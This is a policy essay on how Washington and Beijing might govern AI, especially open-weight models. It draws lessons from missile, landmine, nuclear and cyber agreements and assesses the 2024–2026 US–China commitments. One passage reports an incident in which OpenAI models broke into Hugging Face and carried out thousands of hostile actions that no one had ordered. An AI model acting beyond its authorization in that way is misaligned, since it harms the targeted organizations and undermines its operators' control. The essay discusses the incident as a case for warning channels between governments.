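Seven Western countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, after the Soviet Union had already sold Scud missiles to Egypt, Libya, Syria and others. The regime has no treaty, no inspectors and no penalties of its own. Its 35 members apply it through their national export laws. The *UK export control list* (2025), for example, marks entries that come from the regime with an M.

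Under the strictest rule, members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. The founders chose 500 kilograms because a simple nuclear warhead would weigh about that much.

The regime had some successes. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq had been developing a missile called Condor II, and the project collapsed in the early 1990s, partly because members refused to supply parts. But North Korea had acquired Scuds from Egypt, taken them apart and learned to build its own, and by the late 1980s it was selling missiles to Iran. North Korea took about a decade to go from importing missiles to exporting them, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights can offer them to others the same day.

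The 500-kilogram threshold also became less useful as weapons changed. Iran's Shahed-136 drone carries roughly 50 kilograms for well over 1,000 kilometers. It falls into the regime's looser category, but Russia has used thousands of them to bomb Ukrainian cities. The rule was too strict to maintain for large drones. The United States refused to sell armed drones to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and all three bought Chinese ones. In 2020 the US government announced that it would treat slower drones more leniently.

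A limit on AI models could become outdated in the same way if cheap small models caused more damage than a few giant ones. That is a reason to review both the list of dangerous skills and the pass mark.

Missile controls also offer a useful precedent for Washington and Beijing, because China once accepted a numerical limit on dangerous exports in exchange for sanctions relief. In October 1994 it promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles that met the Missile Technology Control Regime's standard of a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometer range, and the United States lifted sanctions in return. China had not helped write the standard and still isn't a member of the regime. The two governments later quarreled over Chinese sales of missile parts, and Washington imposed new sanctions on Chinese companies.

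### A landmine ban without the major powers

The campaign against anti-personnel mines instead sought a complete ban and accepted that some powerful countries would stay out. The American delegation left the 1997 negotiations after other states rejected its proposals. According to the Arms Control Association, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, said the other states "were not prepared to pay any price" to have the United States join.

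The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (UNMAS) requires members to destroy their stocks of mines within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time for clearance. They may keep the "minimum number absolutely necessary" for research and training in mine clearance. Each year they report how many mines they have, with lot numbers where possible. If members doubt a report, a majority can send up to nine experts on 72 hours' notice. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that the treaty lacked the extensive verification found in other major agreements.

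The Mine Ban Treaty worked well for many years without the United States as a member. Its members have destroyed over 53 million mines (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2026). In a paper from the UN disarmament office, UNODA, Jody Williams, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign, called it "arguably the most successful disarmament treaty ever". The treaty even seems to have influenced the United States, which didn't produce new mines, used them in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave banned types to no one until it supplied Ukraine in 2024 (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026).

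The war in Ukraine then put the treaty under severe strain. Russia had never joined and has the world's largest stock of anti-personnel mines, according to Delval and Rogers (2026) in *Legality and Reality*. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty, with Poland leaving last, on February 20, 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Finland plans to acquire a million mines, Overton (2026) writes in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*. In December 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that allows American forces to use mines anywhere in the world.

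Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the toll partly to new use and production of mines.

A rule meant to keep members in the treaty may have encouraged some of them to leave. A member can leave six months after giving notice, but not while it is fighting a war. Delval and Rogers explain that the five countries wanted to leave while they still legally could. Ukraine, already at war, announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow this. If an AI agreement forbade withdrawal during a crisis, a government that expected a crisis would have a similar reason to leave early.

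A US–China agreement would instead include the two strongest powers and leave out most other countries. That is probably better for controlling new models, but the pressure to leave could still come from an outsider, as it did from Russia.

The exception for mine-clearance training is a precedent for giving approved researchers access to withheld models, but unlike a stolen mine, a stolen model could be copied any number of times.

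### Uranium, chips and copies

Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. One reason is that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be counted.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check a plant's material much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

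missing material = (starting stock + receipts − shipments) − measured stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 60. It should have 280. If inspectors measure 277, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. That gap could be a measurement error, but the same gap three years in a row would be alarming, because it would total 9 kilograms and the IAEA treats 8 as roughly enough for a bomb.

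The equation works for plutonium, which can't be copied, but not for model weights. A developer might start with one copy of the weights, receive none, send out a million and still have one.

Many researchers see advanced chips as the uranium of AI because chips can be counted. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare training a model to enriching uranium, since both are long, expensive processes that depend on equipment few companies can supply. A chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself, because it does the processing. Chips are easier to control in one way, because some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, while each of the items with both civilian and military uses that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips aren't radioactive, so border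 guards can't detect them the way they detect uranium.

Those features make chips useful for checking a limit on training, but chips are much less useful once a model is public. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing weights. They cite historical research showing that a design is often not enough to build a bomb, because the builder still needs the material and the skill. Someone who downloads weights, however, can skip training, the stage that needs the most chips.

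Even one of the strictest proposed treaties would leave people enough unmonitored computing power to run GLM-5.3, one of the most capable public hacking models. The treaty, drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Together, those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory (80 each), and GLM-5.3 needs about 743 at one byte per weight. The 16 chips provide about a millionth of the computing power that the world's AI chips had in late 2025. Lowering the allowance might stop this, but inspectors would then have to monitor many small companies and university departments.

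Supporters of chip controls once had a reason to worry less about developers publishing their models. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes the view that publishing a model that cost billions of dollars to train would be "financial suicide". No published model is known to have cost that much, so the prediction may still hold for the most expensive models. But training costs have not stopped Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral from publishing models only months behind the best.

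### Scholars who reject the nuclear comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected objections to the comparison. Critics point out that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a narrow military one, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the work of developing AI. They also see no shared view of AI's danger like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Some add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, so an AI agency modeled on it would start with the same weakness.

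Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows which policies won't work. That is the comparison's main value for open weights. Material accounting is the most successful tool in nuclear control, but it fails for model files, and understanding why keeps negotiators from relying on it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also defends the comparison. It argues that nuclear arms control has the longest record of hostile superpowers checking on each other, and that AI researchers already understand ideas such as deterrence. The record is relevant to relations between Washington and Beijing, but researchers can understand these ideas without the ideas applying to AI. The paper acknowledges that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly.

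The political history may be a better guide than the technical one. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Beijing could object to a ban on open weights for the same reason if the ban left the United States with the best closed models. Boudreaux and colleagues think the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar bargain on AI until they agree on what a stable situation would look like.

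The United States and China have not reached that point with their own AI programs. They are closer to it when it comes to keeping AI from criminals and terrorists, whom neither wants to arm. But the nuclear powers made their bargain in 1968, when only five countries had the bomb, whereas open-weight AI models are already available online.

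## Can limits on use replace limits on possession?

Governments can no longer keep today's open-weight models from anyone, but each can still promise not to use AI in certain ways. That promise doesn't depend on who else has the models.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states make and store them, and many states reserved the right to retaliate when they joined. The main European powers had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, probably because each feared retaliation. Italy and Iraq had also joined, but both used gas against countries that had little ability to retaliate with it, Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iran in the 1980s. Governments eventually banned possession too, partly because a state with a stockpile can quickly break a promise not to use it. They can't do the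 same for AI models that are already public, so a promise about how those models are used would have to work without a ban on possession.

### What the two governments have promised

| Commitment | What it covers | Form | How the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's own written summary | It can't |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Nearly identical written statements | By seeing whether anyone answers |
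| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Military decisions, or perhaps only major ones | An American official's spoken account | It can't |

The Lima statement consists of separate summaries that the US and Chinese governments published of a meeting between Biden and Xi. Both summaries affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) incorrectly describes the statement as an agreement that the two leaders signed. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes it more broadly as a promise not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. The wording leaves out most of those systems, so either country could let AI analyze radar signals, choose targets or recommend a launch, provided that a person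 makes the final decision.

That person might have only minutes to decide and little reason to doubt the machine. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of five American missiles was false. A less skeptical officer might have reported the attack as real, and a human would still have been in control.

Neither government can check whether the other keeps the Lima promise, because launch procedures are among the most closely guarded secrets either has. Both still have an obvious interest in keeping it, since no leader wants a software error to start a nuclear war. That interest makes the promise believable, but it probably also means neither side gave up anything it wanted.

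The September 2026 agreement on AI incidents is better documented. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The main difference is that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI". Neither version defines an incident, names the office that would receive reports or sets a deadline for reporting.

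On November 10, Bessent said either government could use the channel to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). That is clear enough for a closed model, whose developer can usually see what it has done. But if an unknown person in Europe used Kimi K3 to attack a bank, it is unclear whether that would count as an incident involving a Chinese model, and Beijing might not know about it.

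The Shenzhen understanding is the vaguest. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Trump and Xi also disagreed on AI more generally that day, with Trump rejecting global regulation and Xi calling for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

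Udinmwen wrote on November 28 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could include a written version of the understanding. They could also explain it in official talks on military AI, which Camp and Bachman had earlier proposed to build on the Lima statement. Such talks could settle whether a human is "involved" only by approving each strike or also by switching on a system that then chooses its own targets.

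### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

The closest precedent for a promise about how states use software is an agreement on hacking. On September 25, 2015, President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying, so it would not have forbidden the theft of personnel records on about 22 million people, which the US government had discovered earlier that year. American officials believed the hackers were Chinese. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline.

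The security firm CrowdStrike soon reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the announcement. But FireEye, another security firm, found that break-ins by groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state had fallen by about 90 percent in the two years to mid-2016. Its study covered 262 break-ins by 72 such groups since 2013.

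Some of this fall may reflect hackers getting better at hiding. But even if investigators had become half as likely to notice each break-in, the true number would have fallen by 80 percent, to 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent, of its earlier level. At least part of the decline was therefore probably real.

The agreement can't explain all of the decline, which began more than a year earlier, in mid-2014. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganization of the Chinese military and to growing public exposure of Chinese hacking. In May 2014, the United States also charged five Chinese military officers with stealing from American companies. Shortly before the 2015 summit, Washington was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, and Beijing sent a senior security official to negotiate. The agreement gave Beijing a way to avoid those sanctions, and the threat of them may have mattered more than the promise itself.

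The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. A month later, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with taking part in a hacking campaign against at least 45 technology companies, and said they had worked with China's main civilian intelligence service. China denied the accusations. By then, the two countries were in a trade war and their regular talks on cybercrime had stopped.

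The Shenzhen understanding lacks the pressure that probably made the 2015 promise effective for a while. Companies and security firms could find and publish evidence of a theft, and Washington had a penalty ready. But no outsider can see whether a human approved an order inside the Chinese or American military, and neither government has announced a penalty for acting without that approval.

### Three attacks

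Suppose Chinese military hackers use an AI agent to shut down the power grid in Texas, or American ones do the same in Guangdong. A promise about state conduct would cover either attack, because a government ordered it. Such a promise could build on a voluntary rule from 2015, when experts from 20 governments, including China and the United States, agreed at the United Nations that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure.

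A country can also easily prepare for an attack without breaking a limit on use. In 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. China denied responsibility. Someone who has broken into a water company's network may be spying or preparing for war, and the evidence looks much the same. Werbach doubts that either country will give up its ability to carry out cyberattacks that use previously unknown flaws. If he is right, the two governments are unlikely to accept a limit on possession for their own arsenals. A promise not to attack hospitals, power and water in peacetime would restrict them less and is more plausible.

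Open-weight models don't make this promise harder to keep, but they make a breach harder to trace. Suppose investigators think at first that a state and a criminal group are equally likely to have carried out an attack. They then find custom software that they would expect in 80 percent of state attacks but only 5 percent of criminal ones. They can now be

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) ≈ 94 percent

sure that a state was responsible. If they find only traces of GLM-5.3, and both kinds of attackers use it equally often, they are still at 50 percent. They would have to rely on other evidence, such as the choice of target, the rented servers or intercepted messages. A guilty government would also find it easier to blame criminals.

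Suppose a criminal gang in China uses an open model to lock an American hospital's records and demand a ransom. British officials have already seen a rise in attacks of roughly this kind. A promise about the Chinese government's own conduct doesn't cover the gang, but a duty to police Chinese territory partly does. The UN experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. Washington would send Beijing the addresses of the servers involved, and Chinese police would have the hosting company save its records and shut the servers down before they searched for the gang.

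The two countries' police can work together on other crimes. According to Xinhua's September list, they had recently solved several cases involving new synthetic drugs and caught dozens of suspects. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also welcomed Chinese export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl. But this kind of help depends on politics. Beijing suspended cooperation on drugs in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume it for more than a year. Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at Washington's request in January 2022, but the cooperation ended after it invaded Ukraine the next month.

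A government's duty to police its territory has gaps even when relations are good. A hacking gang could live in one country and rent servers in another. A government can say it didn't know about the gang, and it may not want to arrest hackers who also work for it. Files leaked in 2024 from the Chinese company i-Soon showed that private contractors were selling hacking services to China's police and intelligence agencies.

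In the last case, a few people with no government behind them use an open model to help make a pathogen. Promises about how states use AI do not apply to them. The Biological Weapons Convention already requires its members, including the United States and China, to prohibit and prevent such weapons on their territory, and another law is unlikely to deter people planning mass murder. If they run the model offline, no hosting company can notice what they ask it. The two governments would have to make later steps harder, such as buying materials, and limit the damage if someone succeeded.

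### Warnings, software flaws and DNA orders

Incident warnings would help most when a model does something its owner did not intend. Suppose the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into Alibaba instead. Chinese investigators would have seen thousands of hostile actions over several days, apparently from an American company. They could easily have mistaken this for a US government operation. A warning from Washington might have listed the servers the models were using and explained that nobody had ordered the attack. Alibaba could then have blocked those servers, and Beijing would have had a reason to wait before responding.

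Beijing might not have believed the explanation, but logs that Alibaba could compare with its own would make it easier to believe. The governments should also allow warnings about models that neither controls. The first sign of a new attack with an open model will probably come from a victim, who could be in either country.

Software flaws are another natural subject for agreement, because American and Chinese hospitals and banks use many of the same programs. Lim and Kok report that experts see room for cooperation on these flaws despite the rivalry. The subject has become more urgent because AI finds flaws faster than many organizations can repair them.

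But current practice makes sharing awkward. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. It also bars people from telling foreigners other than the product's maker about undisclosed flaws. Outside researchers have found that the reports also reach China's civilian intelligence service. The United States has a process for deciding which of the flaws its agencies discover to disclose and which to keep for spying. Each government would therefore worry that if it reported a flaw, the other would use it as a weapon.

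The easiest way around this is for governments to report flaws to the software's maker instead of to each other. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported a serious flaw in Log4j, free software used in huge numbers of programs around the world, to the volunteers who maintain it, and they wrote a repair that everyone could use. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. A useful first agreement would be a promise not to punish researchers for reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it. The governments could also exchange information about flaws that already have repairs but that attackers are still exploiting, which carries less risk because those flaws are no longer secret.

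Screening DNA orders addresses the biological case. Many laboratories order custom DNA from suppliers, and scientists can use it to build some viruses. A careful supplier compares each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and checks the customer's identity. These checks work equally well against users of open and closed models because the supplier doesn't need to know which AI model, if any, helped write the order.

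The present checks on orders are weak. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had used simple tricks to disguise orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled them. AI can also help disguise orders. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft used AI design tools to rewrite the genes for toxins and other dangerous proteins, and the screening software missed many of them. The team worked with suppliers on an update, and the updated software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

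Better software alone would not be enough while suppliers work separately. Suppose each of 38 suppliers catches 90 percent of disguised orders. A buyer who tries them all has a chance of

1 − 0.9³⁸ ≈ 98 percent

of finding at least one that fills the order. If every supplier shared its refusals, and one refusal stopped the buyer everywhere, the buyer would succeed only if the first supplier made a mistake. The chance would fall to 10 percent. A buyer using several false names could do better than that, so suppliers would also have to check identities.

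China has some of the world's largest DNA suppliers, so a warning system that excluded them would leave an obvious way around it. American and Chinese scientists have worked together on biosecurity before. In 2021 Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies published voluntary guidelines on responsible conduct for biologists. Screening, however, would need legal force in both countries, because a supplier that skips the checks can offer faster and cheaper service.

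Screening would not stop someone who got a pathogen from nature or from a laboratory. Desktop machines that make DNA could also let a buyer avoid suppliers, unless the machines' manufacturers built in the same checks. Early detection of outbreaks would still help. The two governments could test wastewater and share the results, although the quarrel over the origins of Covid has made Beijing wary of outside questions about disease.

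### Are promises about use worth having?

Promises about use are easy to make, which is a good reason to be suspicious of them. In the Lima statement, the two sides agreed to something they both already wanted, and the 2015 promise lost force once relations worsened. Easy promises can also be harmful if they replace harder ones. A government could point to the Shenzhen understanding as progress on AI risk while its developers published models that were increasingly capable of hacking.

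Supporters reply that the talks and contacts that accompany a promise may be more useful than its wording. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability last. Bessent's claim in his November speech was narrower. He said the dialogue is meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.

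US–China crisis channels have a mixed record. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, Chinese officials did not answer the US ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. But in October 2020, after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, the top American general, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that none was coming. The two men had known each other for years, which supports the argument for building contacts early.

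Chinese leaders have often used silence to show displeasure, and a new telephone line would not change that. An AI channel might avoid some of this problem if it connected technical staff instead of ministers. Answering a warning about a runaway program is less political than taking a call from the Pentagon, and both sides would usually want the information.

Promises about use can partly replace limits on possession, but only for what the two states themselves do, and even then each side often can't verify the other's compliance. They do little to restrain criminals and terrorists, so the case for keeping more dangerous models unpublished remains. The joint measures are worth having even if Washington and Beijing never agree on a release threshold, because hospitals need repaired software and DNA suppliers need good checks.

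The incident channel would be the easiest of these commitments to test. Each government could send the other a practice warning at a random time every month and record how long it took to get a reply from someone who understood it. If replies took days, both sides would know before a real incident that the channel did not work.
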